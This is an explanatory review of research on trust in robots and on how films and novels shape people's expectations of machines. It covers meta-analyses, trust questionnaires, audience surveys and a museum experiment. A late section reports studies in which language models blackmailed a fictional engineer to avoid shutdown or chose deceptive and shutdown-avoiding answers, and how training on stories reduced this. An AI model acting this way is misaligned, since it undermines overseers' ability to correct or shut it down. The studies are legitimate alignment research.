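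The figures for attributes are harder to interpret. In experiments, changing a robot's attributes had a medium effect on trust, but correlational studies found almost no link. Experimenters may have compared robots that differed a great deal, while the correlational studies had only whatever variation happened to be present. Results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat studies as measuring one effect only if sampling error accounts for at least 75% of the variation between their results. Here it accounted for about 5% in the correlational studies and 36% in the experiments, so each average combines some quite different results.

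The evidence on human causes is the thinnest, with only two experiments. One found practically no effect (+0.01) and the other a large one (−0.88). The pooled value of −0.02 is so close to the first result that the second can have had only about 3% of the weight in the average. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics had been carefully studied and found to make no difference. They attributed the result to a shortage of studies.

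### Later analyses of automation, robots and AI

Schaefer and colleagues extended the work to automation of all kinds in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). They analysed 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from another 16. In the group comparisons, human causes now had a medium effect, with a Hedges' *g* (*d* corrected for small samples) of 0.49, almost as large as the 0.53 for the automation itself. In the correlations, trust was still more strongly related to the automation than to human causes, at 0.41 against 0.16. There were too few studies of the environment to calculate its effect.

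The finding that people's characteristics hardly matter lasted five years. The 2016 analysis does not show that the finding was wrong about robots, because its figures include many other machines. But Hancock and a partly different team returned to robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) and this time found significant causes in all three categories. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* summarises these studies and reports that robot causes still had more influence than human ones. Its example of a human cause that had become significant is satisfaction with the interaction, a reaction people can have only after meeting the robot.

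The same group's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues, later pooled data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. All three categories predicted trust. Specific predictors included reliability and anthropomorphism, meaning human-like features or behaviour. Some of the predictors have no bearing on how well the AI performs.

In *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on trust "threadbare" and said that the effects of context were among the least studied. The AI analysis also left out anyone under 18 and all medical patients, though both groups now often encounter chatbots and care robots. Hancock added that people could use the group's model to increase trust in malevolent systems.

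His last point applies to the whole series of analyses, which show what raises or lowers trust but contain almost nothing about calibration. A cause that raises trust in a good machine may raise it just as much in a bad one. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how well a system's workings are explained and how much people trust it. Designers who add explanations for this reason would make things worse if the explanations also increased people's trust in the system's wrong answers.

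Averages across very different robots can also hide effects that depend on the job. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on the "uncanny valley", the idea that machines which look almost but not quite human strike people as eerie. Of 41 studies that tested whether this affects trust or related outcomes, 17 found a direct effect. Others found an effect only under certain conditions, or none. In one study, people trusted highly human-like robots less for mechanical jobs such as cleaning a room, and generally preferred moderately human-like ones. The review sorts causes into user, agent and environment, much as Hancock and colleagues did in 2011, but this effect depends on the combination of robot and task.

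### Three layers of trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation to find out what makes trust vary. They distinguished three layers of trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which reflects factors such as culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the task, the risks, and the person's workload and mood. Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the particular system. Initial learned trust forms before the person uses the system, and dynamic learned trust changes as they see what it does.

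For example, a hospital is about to send a robot to help a woman out of bed. Her dispositional trust comes from liking gadgets and generally expecting them to work. Being in pain with nobody else in the room affects her situational trust. A neighbour has told her that the robot is clumsy, which lowers her initial learned trust. When the robot lifts her smoothly, her dynamic learned trust goes up.

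Beliefs held before first contact can therefore affect trust in two ways. Her general beliefs about machines are part of her disposition, and anything she has heard about this robot affects her initial learned trust. A film about a dangerous robot could make her warier of all robots, or she might treat it as information about this one. A single trust rating taken after the lift could not separate these effects from each other or from her reaction to the lift.

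Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, measured several of the layers separately. The final sample was 28 people who had never dealt with a humanoid service robot. They met TIAGo, a robotic housekeeping assistant with a humanoid form, wheels and one arm. Participants unboxed the robot, watched a short demonstration, gave an interview and filled in questionnaires about automation, robots in general and how anxious they felt. They also rated their trust in TIAGo. The robot, secretly steered by an operator, then drove towards them from 3.7 metres away, and they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. They rated their trust again, and the robot repeated the approach once.

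On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 5.10 to 5.34 after the first approach and 5.54 after the second. The table gives the correlation of each prior measure with trust at each of the three times.

| Measured beforehand | Trust before the approaches | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negative attitude to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
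| Anxiety at that moment | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |

As people got used to the robot, anxiety and the general tendency to trust automation became less closely related to trust, but negative attitudes to robots did not. This is some of the more direct evidence that people's prior beliefs still matter after they have met the robot.

The study had only 28 participants, though, so a correlation of −0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.78, and the apparent decline from 0.40 to 0.20 could easily be chance. The robot did little except drive forward and stop, so people had hardly any performance to judge. They also gave their "initial" rating after the unboxing and the demonstration, when they had already seen some of what TIAGo could do. The study did not experimentally change participants' attitudes, so something else about these people may explain both the attitudes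 and the distrust.

The study also measured behaviour, by recording how close people let the robot come. The average was 35 centimetres the first time and 19 the second. The robot's height made a clear difference on the first approach, when people stopped the tall version at 47 centimetres and the short one at 23. But the distance had no significant relationship with how much people said they trusted the robot. Personal space may be a poor indicator of trust, and the result is one more reason not to infer people's trust from their behaviour.

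### How Schaefer built a trust scale

In their 2011 analysis, Hancock and colleagues noted that researchers nearly always measured trust in robots once, after the interaction, by asking people. Schaefer wanted a questionnaire that could detect changes in trust, so she developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) over six experiments in her 2013 doctoral dissertation.

Schaefer first used the theory of trust to identify causes of trust related to the human, the robot and the environment, and assembled a pool of 172 possible items. Two experiments examined which physical features and apparent functions lead people to call a machine a robot. This was sensible, because people asked about "a robot" will answer according to what they think a robot is. Schaefer then cut down the pool with statistical techniques and had experts review what was left. This produced a 40-item scale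 and a 14-item version that the experts thought might be enough for some tasks. Two final experiments tested the scale's validity.

A 2016 chapter by Schaefer gives slightly different numbers, with a pool of 156 items reduced to 42 and then to the final 40.

Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will do things such as be dependable, act consistently or malfunction. Negative items are reversed, so an answer of 20% for "malfunction" counts as 80%. The trust score is the average of all the items, from 0 to 100%.

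The following example uses the 11 short-form items that can be identified. Clara, who is invented, works on a hospital ward that is getting a delivery robot. She has never used one and imagines that it will chat with the staff. Once it arrives, it brings the right supplies every time but barely communicates.

| What percentage of the time will this robot… | Before | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| be dependable | 60 | 70 |
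| be reliable | 60 | 70 |
| be unresponsive (reversed) | 20 → 80 | 50 → 50 |
| be predictable | 50 | 80 |
| act consistently | 60 | 80 |
| provide feedback | 80 | 20 |
| meet the needs of the task | 70 | 60 |
| provide appropriate information | 80 | 40 |
| communicate with people | 90 | 20 |
| perform exactly as instructed | 70 | 80 |
| follow directions | 70 | 90 |
| **Average** | **70** | **60** |

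Clara's overall trust score has fallen by ten points. Her average on the six items about doing the job dependably and as told has risen from about 62 to 78, but her average on the four items about communicating and responding has fallen from about 83 to 33. If she needs the robot only for deliveries, she probably trusts it more in the way that matters to her than she did a week ago. A researcher who published only the overall scores would report that experience had reduced her trust.

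Clara's first answers are also predictions, so the scale is useful for studying expectations. An expectation gap is the difference between what she predicted and how she thinks the robot performed during the week. The change in her score doesn't quite measure this, because her second set of answers is another forecast. That forecast would match her view of the past week only if she expected the next week to be just like it.

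### Does the scale measure trust?

George Mason University's HRI Scale Database rates questionnaires for research on robots. In its *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* entry, Schaefer's 2016 chapter passes four of 13 checks, a rating of 31%. The chapter explains how items were generated and removed, lists the final ones and reports a test of validity. But it does not define trust, and only 11 of the 14 items in its short form can be identified in the text. Researchers who report results from the 14-item version should therefore say which items they used.

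The rating covers what the chapter reports, and a chapter leaves out much of what a dissertation contains. According to Razin and Feigh's (2023) comparison of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Schaefer's dissertation does discuss definitions of trust. Some of the failed checks are still serious. One requires ten respondents for every item in the original pool, or 1,720 people for 172 items.

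Without a definition, some of the 40 items are hard to justify. Respondents estimate how often the robot will be "conscious" and "lifelike", know friend from foe, and keep classified information secure. The last two make sense for an army robot, but a robot vacuum cleaner would lose points on all four. Each item is worth 2.5 points, so if an owner answered 0% to eight items that had nothing to do with vacuuming, the score could not exceed 80 out of 100, even for a machine that had never failed. Researchers can reasonably compare one robot's scores before and after an encounter, but comparing a vacuum cleaner's score with an army robot's is much more doubtful.

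The database also lists no reported factor analysis, a statistical method for discovering whether the items measure one thing or several. Such an analysis would be useful because a single average may not mean much if beliefs about communication and beliefs about dependable work can move in opposite directions, as they do in Clara's answers.

Nor did the chapter report the scale's reliability, in the sense of whether answers to the different items agree. Researchers usually calculate this with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, the formula is:

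α = *k r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one, but they point out that alpha rises with the number of items. If the items correlate at 0.15 on average, the lowest average they consider acceptable, an 11-item scale has an alpha of 0.66, below both thresholds, while a 40-item scale has an alpha of 0.88, above both. So even if the chapter had reported a high alpha for the full scale, that would not have shown that all 40 items measure the same thing.

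### Other questionnaires

The main alternative for automation is a checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and others express suspicion, for example that it is deceptive. The checklist is short and fits almost any machine, and robot researchers often use it too. But people use it to rate their overall impression of a system, whereas with Schaefer's items they predict particular behaviour, so Schaefer's approach seems better suited to a study of expectations.

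Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman thought both kinds of questionnaire missed that a person might trust a robot to lift a patient safely but not to tell the truth about the patient's condition. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021) describes the scale they built to measure different dimensions of trust separately. In its original form, people rate how reliable and capable a robot is, which measures trust in its capacity, and how sincere and ethical it is, which measures moral trust. They can also mark a word as not applying to the robot, so someone rating a robot vacuum cleaner does not have to judge its sincerity. Ullman tested the scale by giving people new evidence about a robot or a person on one dimension and checking whether their ratings changed to match.

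Schaefer's scale includes the items "tell the truth" and "protect people", but averages them with all its other items. Moral trust also matters for beliefs that come from stories. Someone who has seen *2001* may fear a computer that works perfectly but has turned against the crew, and a questionnaire about reliability would not detect that fear.

Researchers often set out to study one kind of trust in robots but measure another. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed 33 experiments from 2018 and 2019 and sorted them by whether they concerned trust in a robot's performance or trust in it as a social partner. They found that researchers often confused the two, and that many who wanted to study social trust had no objective way to measure it.

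Another weakness of questionnaires is that people usually risk nothing by answering them, whereas trust, under Lee and See's definition, requires that the person could be harmed. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook vulnerability. It made a difference in one experiment that Law and Scheutz reviewed, in which people sat in a simulated self-driving car and could take over whenever they liked. Those who believed that a crash would give them a small electric shock took over more often and said it was because they did not trust the car, even though it drove the same way for everybody.

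### What the pooled results can show about prior beliefs

The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues provides little evidence on whether people's beliefs before they meet a robot affect how much they trust it. They listed existing attitudes to robots, previous experience and training among the subjects that hardly anyone had studied. Their 21 extra search terms included "attitudes" and "prior experience", but not expectations, reputation or the media. The pooled correlation between human factors and trust had a margin of error running from 0 to 0.19. It combined beliefs with abilities and personality, so prior beliefs could have had a substantial effect that the analysis did not detect.

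The finding that performance matters most is also limited to people who had watched or used a robot, and had therefore seen some of its performance. Hancock and colleagues mention military robots that units never took out of the box, often because the robots had a bad reputation or looked complicated. Prior beliefs alone may have decided whether those robots were used. The meta-analysis could not include such cases because there was no interaction to study, so it probably understates the importance of reputation.

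Later analyses found larger effects for human causes, but they grouped satisfaction with a robot with personality and experience, so we can't tell how much of the effect is due to beliefs formed in advance. Those beliefs also differ in kind. *Trust in the Danger Zone* gave people several questionnaires about their expectations of automation and attitudes to robots, and the answers did not reduce to one underlying kind of trust. For instance, the correlation between having high expectations of automation and thinking that it either works perfectly or not at all was only about 0.22, so a meta-analysis that combined the two would be averaging measures of different beliefs.

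Individual studies suggest that a robot's reputation affects trust. In a 2018 experiment that used Schaefer's scale, actors posing as other participants expressed views about a robot, and people trusted the robot more when those views were favourable. *Examining initial trust development and trusting intentions toward humanoid social robots* (Hwang, Shim and Hwang, 2026) surveyed 375 Americans about trust before any direct experience. The main influences included reputation, expected benefits and the belief that rules and safeguards were in place. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, found that reputation is also among the strongest predictors of trust between people.

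On the other hand, calling something a robot may have little effect on trust. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) had 1,077 Americans play a trust game, in which they decided how much money to give a hypothetical opponent who might return some of it. Describing the opponent as a robot or AI made no overall difference to how much players trusted it, and the most trusted opponent was a robot called jdrx894, ahead of an opponent called Michael. If most people strongly distrusted robots in general, whether because of films or something else, the robot opponents would probably have been trusted less. But the players only had to hand over money, and they never met a machine.

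None of these studies isolates what people have picked up from fiction. Schaefer discussed robots in the media in a separate article, but the trust scale has no item on where a respondent's expectations come from. Two people could both score 70 before meeting a robot, one because of a film and the other because of a colleague's recommendation.

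## What do films and novels lead people to expect of machines?

The word "robot" comes from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where it refers to artificial workers who look like people and eventually revolt. Audiences therefore had an idea of what a robot was long before anyone could buy one. Many people today have still seen humanoid robots in films but never encountered one in person.

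Schaefer, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *The Future Of Robotic Design*, argue that fiction affects engineers as well as audiences. What people count as a robot depends partly on current technology and partly on social perceptions, which fictional media help to form. Those perceptions then influence the design of real robots. Schaefer and colleagues trace this process through the history of robots in the media and use the trends to suggest directions for future designs. Because their article is a historical and design analysis rather than an experiment, it can establish that real robots resemble earlier fictional ones, but not that people would have expected something else without the films.

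### What robots can do in films

*Fictional robots as a data source in HRI research* (Kriz, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) analysed the robots in 12 American films. The robots reliably had human-like powers of thought but did not consistently behave like people socially.

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a larger catalogue, gives a different impression of their social skills. It covers 108 robots from 134 films, chosen mainly for their current popularity. Of the 74 humanoid robots, 68 (92%) could interact with people at an almost human level. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding, because a machine such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001* that speaks politely but kills most of the crew, can converse as well as a person without behaving as a person should.

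Saffari and colleagues also sorted the robots by intelligence, from manually operated to self-aware. Film-makers showed little interest in the lower levels, where most real robots were at the time. It is probably hard to build a plot around a machine that simply does its job. In 15% of the films, a robot began as a servant and abandoned its duties during the story.

*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) covers 34 films and franchises, in which robots and people tended to be either friends or enemies. Unlike the most popular commercial robots, the film robots could cope with many complex social settings and do jobs that people normally do. Most of the automation that audiences will use is useful but limited and sometimes wrong, and they see few machines like this on screen.

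Based on the 92% figure, Saffari and colleagues predicted that the public has come to expect fully human-like interaction from future robots, and said the prediction needed testing with questionnaires.

### What audiences expect

Kriz and colleagues surveyed students as well as watching films. The students expected real robots to think like humans but to be less consistently human-like in their social behaviour, which was also the pattern in the films. They may have learned this from films, but they might have expected the same without ever seeing one, since the ordinary computers of 2010 were good at calculation and had no social skills.

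Horstmann and Krämer looked for the sources of expectations more systematically. They used 13 interviews to separate expectations from wishes. Nine students brought up robot films, seven mentioned fears of robots rising against people, and only three had ever interacted with a social robot. Despite these fears, 12 of the 13 said they expected robots not to have a will or consciousness of their own.

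Horstmann and Krämer then surveyed 433 people online, most of them young, well educated and European. About 61% had come across a robotic vacuum cleaner or lawnmower, but only 11% had had contact with a social robot. On average, they remembered nine of 25 robot characters from films and television series.

The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. It included three main variables:

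- Experience with robots, which combined contact with real robots, how often people watched reports about real robots, and how many fictional robots they remembered.
- Estimates of robots' skills, both human-like and machine-like.
- Wider expectations about interacting with robots and having humanoid robots in daily life.

People with more experience gave higher estimates of robots' skills (β = 0.36), and people who gave higher estimates had wider expectations (β = 0.60). These coefficients are standardised, so a β of 0.36 means that, other things being equal, the model predicts skill estimates 0.36 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of experience. Experience had no significant direct link with the wider expectations (β = 0.14), but it was linked to them indirectly through estimates of robots' skills (indirect effect = 0.20).

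People who were enthusiastic about technical devices also gave higher estimates of robots' skills (β = 0.20). Those who felt in control when using technology gave slightly lower estimates (β = −0.17), perhaps because they knew more about what devices can do.

Horstmann and Krämer conclude that media experience leads to high expectations, but "high" is relative. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated robots' machine-like skills at 3.56 on average and their human-like skills at only 1.56. Machine-like skills also dominated the combined skill variable, so people with more experience of robots mostly credited them with more of the abilities expected of a machine. This doesn't fit well with Saffari and colleagues' prediction, although that prediction concerned future robots and their ability to interact, which a machine might have without feelings.

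### Why the "experience" variable cannot isolate fiction

The figure of 0.36 is for a variable that Horstmann and Krämer inferred from what their three measures of experience had in common, not for science fiction alone. The measures' correlations with this variable, called loadings, were 0.66 for remembering fictional robots, 0.52 for watching reports and 0.25 for contact with real robots. Squaring the loadings shows that the common variable accounts for about 44%, 27% and 6% of the variation in these measures, respectively.

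The variable therefore reflects media more than direct contact, and fiction somewhat more than factual reports. But someone who remembers many film robots and never watches documentaries could have the same experience score as someone who remembers fewer and watches documentaries every week. If the two are otherwise alike, the model predicts the same skill estimates for both, so it cannot show whether the film fan learned anything from the films that the documentary viewer did not. To find out, the researchers would have had to enter the three measures separately. They suggested controlling for knowledge of fictional robots in future work.

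Another limitation is that the survey was cross-sectional, so everyone was questioned only once. Films may have raised people's expectations, or people who already expected a lot of robots may have chosen to watch films about them. A third characteristic could also explain both, such as enthusiasm for technology, which was related to experience (β = 0.39) as well as to expectations. The model controlled for enthusiasm, but could not control for characteristics that nobody measured. Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that their results do not establish causes. Experiments that expose some people to a story and others to something else are better suited to establishing them.

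### Do film villains make people afraid?

Horstmann and Krämer first tried to explain fear of robots with a similar model, but rejected it because it fitted the data poorly. They then used two simpler regressions, which counted villains and likeable robots separately. Respondents generally saw nine characters as negative, including HAL, Ultron and the Terminator, and eight as positive, including Wall-E and R2-D2.

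People who remembered more negative characters had a stronger expectation that robots would become a threat, for example by trying to free themselves from humans (β = 0.28). In the regression, each additional negative character remembered was associated with a score about 0.08 points higher on the five-point scale, so the predicted score for someone who remembered all nine was about 0.7 points higher than for someone who remembered none. But the measures of media and contact together explained only about 5% of the variation between people.

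In the other regression, the number of villains people remembered did not significantly predict general anxiety about humanoid robots. The final analysis explained about 17% of the variation in anxiety, and enthusiasm for technology was the only significant predictor (β = −0.32). Remembering villains such as HAL and the Terminator is apparently associated with a particular belief about what robots might do, but not with greater anxiety about humanoid robots in general.

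Even the narrower result has alternative explanations. Horstmann and Krämer based the questions about threats on common science fiction plots, so people who knew the plots may have found the statements more familiar and therefore more plausible. Everyone answered the questions about films and their characters in the same order, and the researchers note that these questions may have influenced later answers. People who already worry about robots may also remember villains better.

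Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films tended to have more positive attitudes to robots. Culture may also make a difference. Bartneck (2004), in *From Fiction to Science*, observes that good fights evil in Japanese manga too, but the two sides do not correspond directly to humans and robots. Results from European viewers may not hold for people who grew up with those stories.

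### What people say shaped their opinions

In three small studies at the University of Salzburg, Bruckenberger, Weiss and colleagues (2013, *The Good, The Bad, The Weird*) asked people where their opinions of robots came from. The studies used IURO, a robot that finds its way through a city by asking pedestrians for directions. Five people in a focus group watched clips of IURO and of film robots, 15 passers-by gave interviews after meeting IURO or watching someone else do so, and 58 people watched a video of it and answered an online survey.

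The table compares how many respondents had come across each source with how many said it had most shaped their opinions about robots.

| Source | Knew robots from it | Said it shaped their opinion most |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 91.4% (films) | 60.3% |
| Media coverage of real robots | 60.3% | 24.1% |
| Personal experience | 20.7% (work) | 15.5% (including toy robots) |

Fiction leads partly because nearly everybody had seen it, but people also named it more often relative to exposure. The number who named fiction was about two-thirds of the number who knew robots from films, while the number who named media coverage was only 40% of the number who had seen any. Within fiction, films accounted for 50 percentage points, cartoon series for 8.6 and books for 1.7, which was one person. The passers-by's answers also suggest that film robots are widely known, since nearly all mentioned R2-D2 and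 C-3PO even though nearly all said they did not like watching science fiction films.

These answers show what people believe influenced them, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the focus group, only two of the five participants thought that fictional robots had affected their attitudes. Bruckenberger and colleagues concluded that the other three were mistaken, because their fears resembled film plots. In the survey, most respondents said that fiction had influenced them, and the researchers accepted this. If researchers count both yes and no as evidence of influence, people's answers cannot count against the theory that fiction shapes attitudes.

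The researchers describe people's feelings about real robots as "double-minded". In the survey, 41.4% thought that highly developed robots might turn against mankind one day, but 81% would have had no safety concerns about meeting IURO in public. Believing that some future machine might be dangerous is consistent with feeling safe around a particular robot on a street in Austria.

Bruckenberger and colleagues also report that people who based their opinions on fiction attributed more positive characteristics to real robots than those who relied on media coverage. But the question was which characteristics a robot *should* have, so the answers are better evidence of what people wanted than of what they expected.

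### A survey that found little connection

If films supply people's mental models of robots, people who know different film robots might describe real ones differently. Banks (2020) tested this in *Optimus Primed* with 410 American adults. Participants first explained in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could, up to three each from screen, print and interactive media, and rated how good and how sympathetic each one was. This order improved on the German survey because naming the characters could not influence the descriptions.

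The descriptions were quite practical. The central words were "tasks", "programmed", "human", "perform" and "machine", and common examples were factory robots and robotic vacuum cleaners. About 72% of people mentioned programming. Neither the number of characters people recalled nor their opinions of those characters predicted which ideas appeared in their descriptions.

The result for the number of characters is weaker evidence than the sample of 410 suggests, because the published statistics imply that the analysis included only 49 people. It could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Comparing individuals could also miss fiction's influence. If nearly all Americans have absorbed much the same picture of robots from films, those who can name nine characters may hold the same picture as those who can name four, and a survey would find no connection even though fiction had influenced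 everybody.

Banks did find one link between the characters people recalled and their reactions to a real robot. After describing robots and recalling characters, participants watched a video of a humanoid robot called Ray. Those who had recalled more likeable and sympathetic characters tended to trust Ray more, attribute more feelings to it and be more willing to work with it. The link was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variation. Some people probably also rate all robots kindly, fictional or real, which may explain the link.

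This research hardly covers novels. Horstmann and Krämer asked only about films and series. Banks's participants recalled an average of 2.1 screen characters and only 0.6 from print, and C-3PO was a common answer even for print. Novels could still influence people indirectly, because film-makers adapt them and borrow their ideas. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, for example, gave its name to Isaac Asimov's "Frankenstein complex", the fear that robots will replace or dominate people, and to the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, which Horstmann and Krämer used to measure general anxiety. Many people who fill in the questionnaire have presumably never read the novel.

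### The contradiction between film robots and real ones

Sandoval, Mubin and Obaid (2014) argue in *Human robot interaction and fiction* that films influence both the design of real robots and what people believe about them, but that real robots cannot do what the films portray. Giving a robot the face or voice of a film character may therefore lead people to expect more than it can do. The position paper analyses popular films and offers design advice, but it does not measure the size of this mismatch or how users react to it.

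A focus group of five, for example, rated the research robot IURO rather negatively just after watching film clips of robots, because its speech and ability to interact fell short of the film robots'. The clips may have caused some of the negative reaction, since almost any research robot would look clumsy straight after Wall-E. All five participants still wanted to meet IURO in person.

The Conversation's *The technology in science fiction is not always what we want* identifies consciousness, autonomy and physical appearance as the main differences between fictional and real robots. As technology changes, an expectation taken from a film can become accurate. In 2014, fluent conversation with a machine was largely something people saw in films, but many people now have it with a chatbot every day. It is harder to tell whether a machine has become conscious, because it can talk like a conscious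 film character whether or not it is conscious.

Users may not want robots like those in films. *Using video preferences to understand the human perception* compares YouTube videos of real and fictional robots. Two real robots, Nao and Shakey, attracted significantly more positive comments than HAL and Astro Boy, and more comments about uses in society. The study warns designers against borrowing blindly from fiction. The advice is sensible, but the comparison only weakly supports it, because people commenting on a clip of HAL are mostly reacting to a character in a story. Their comments may not reveal what they would want from a machine at home.

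### How designers borrow from fiction

Engineers and designers watch the same films as everyone else, and some refer to them in their publications. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues, 2019) reports a search of a large library of computing research for 18 famous fictional robots. The search found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017, or between two and three publications a year. Voice and dialogue were becoming popular points of reference. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical ones did. Most mentions were neutral or optimistic, so if researchers borrow from films, they seem to draw on helpful companions more readily than on warnings.

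Searches that aren't limited to robots find more papers that refer to science fiction. Saffari and colleagues cite a count of 232 papers in the same library that refer to *Star Trek*. According to *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025), Philipp Jordan and colleagues found 83 papers at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, that draw on science fiction. Some researchers use fiction systematically, for instance by cataloguing hand gestures or screen designs from films, while others mention it only in passing. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a paper that mentions KITT, the talking car from a television series, to say that driverless cars are no longer fiction.

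Counting mentions is an imprecise way to measure influence, because a paper that opens with HAL may not have been influenced by the film, and a designer can copy Wall-E's eyes without citing anything. Real robots also differ from fictional ones for reasons unrelated to expectations, and cost can evidently outweigh the influence of fiction. Saffari and colleagues found that 85% of humanoid film robots were made of metal, whereas most real social robots are plastic, which is cheaper and easier to shape.

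Ideas also travel from engineers to film-makers. *Fiction meets fact* describes how technicians and film-makers worked together in a think tank to create a realistic vision of the future for *Minority Report* (2002). When a later product resembles something in that film, its designers may have copied the film, or the film may have shown what engineers were already planning. The resemblance alone does not show which happened, so the historical argument of Schaefer and colleagues is harder to test.

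### AI personas and the stories they learn from

Fiction can influence a chatbot even if no designer decides to borrow from it. The large language models behind chatbots learn by predicting text, including stories about artificial intelligence. Developers then train the model to respond as a helpful assistant, which the AI company Anthropic regards as one of many characters the model can simulate. In Anthropic's account, the model learns these characters from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes HAL and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for an AI assistant and suggests adding better role models to the training data.

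In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AIs affect how Anthropic's model Claude behaves. In earlier tests, models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that in situations safety training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories, "most likely" from science fiction. Claude did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training Claude on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but less direct evidence that old science fiction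 caused the problem, because the researchers added good stories without removing bad ones.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did remove some. They trained small language models on different collections of text, then asked the models thousands of questions, each with a safe answer and a harmful one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer. The researchers wrote the added documents to match the first set of questions, but not the second.

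| Training text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Because the researchers controlled each model's training text, they could establish cause, which a survey of filmgoers cannot do. But they could not isolate the effect of fiction any better than Horstmann and Krämer did. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories about villains such as HAL, and the added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction. The bad examples also had less effect than the good ones, and none on the unmatched questions. After all the models received the same further training as assistants, the one trained on extra documents about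 badly behaved AIs chose harmful answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* that people are meeting personas that developers designed with AI stories in mind, and even trained on them, so it is not surprising when the personas seem to fulfil expectations from those stories. She does not think science fiction is to blame, and the article attributes people's habit of treating AI as human to a mixture of causes. But such personas could make mistaken expectations harder to correct. Someone who expects a delivery robot to chat like C-3PO will find out within minutes that it can't, whereas someone who believes that a chatbot has feelings, as film computers often do, may take its similar way of talking as confirmation.

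## Does fiction make people trust machines more or less?

Writers on this subject often confuse three claims: that fiction makes people afraid of machines, that it makes them readier to accept machines, and that it mainly gives them examples to use when talking about machines. On the last view, someone who says "like the Terminator" may only be giving a familiar name to a worry they already had. The claims are compatible, since a frightening film could make viewers warier of military robots while a gentle one makes a household robot seem useful, and both would supply examples.

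Researchers have rarely measured trust itself. They have usually asked about fear, eeriness, usefulness or willingness to buy, but a person may find a robot pleasant and useful without depending on it when something is at stake. Banks did ask about trust in a survey, but showing that a story affected trust requires an experiment in which the researcher decides who gets the story.

### A story read before meeting a robot

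The best-known experiment took place at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria, and used Telenoid, a puppet-sized android that transmits a human operator's voice and facial expressions. For *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Mara, Appel and colleagues recruited 75 visitors aged 17 to 68 who had never encountered the robot. They randomly assigned each visitor to receive a one-page science fiction story with Telenoid as a character, a one-page leaflet about the robot, or nothing.

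Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. The museum employee who spoke through Telenoid asked set questions, such as how the visitor had travelled to the museum, and did not know what the visitor had read. The story and the leaflet described the same appearance, functions and purpose, including helping elderly people stay in touch with their families. The researchers wanted the texts to differ only in whether they told a story.

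The table gives the visitors' average ratings afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Read beforehand | Usefulness of the robot | Willingness to acquire and use it |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

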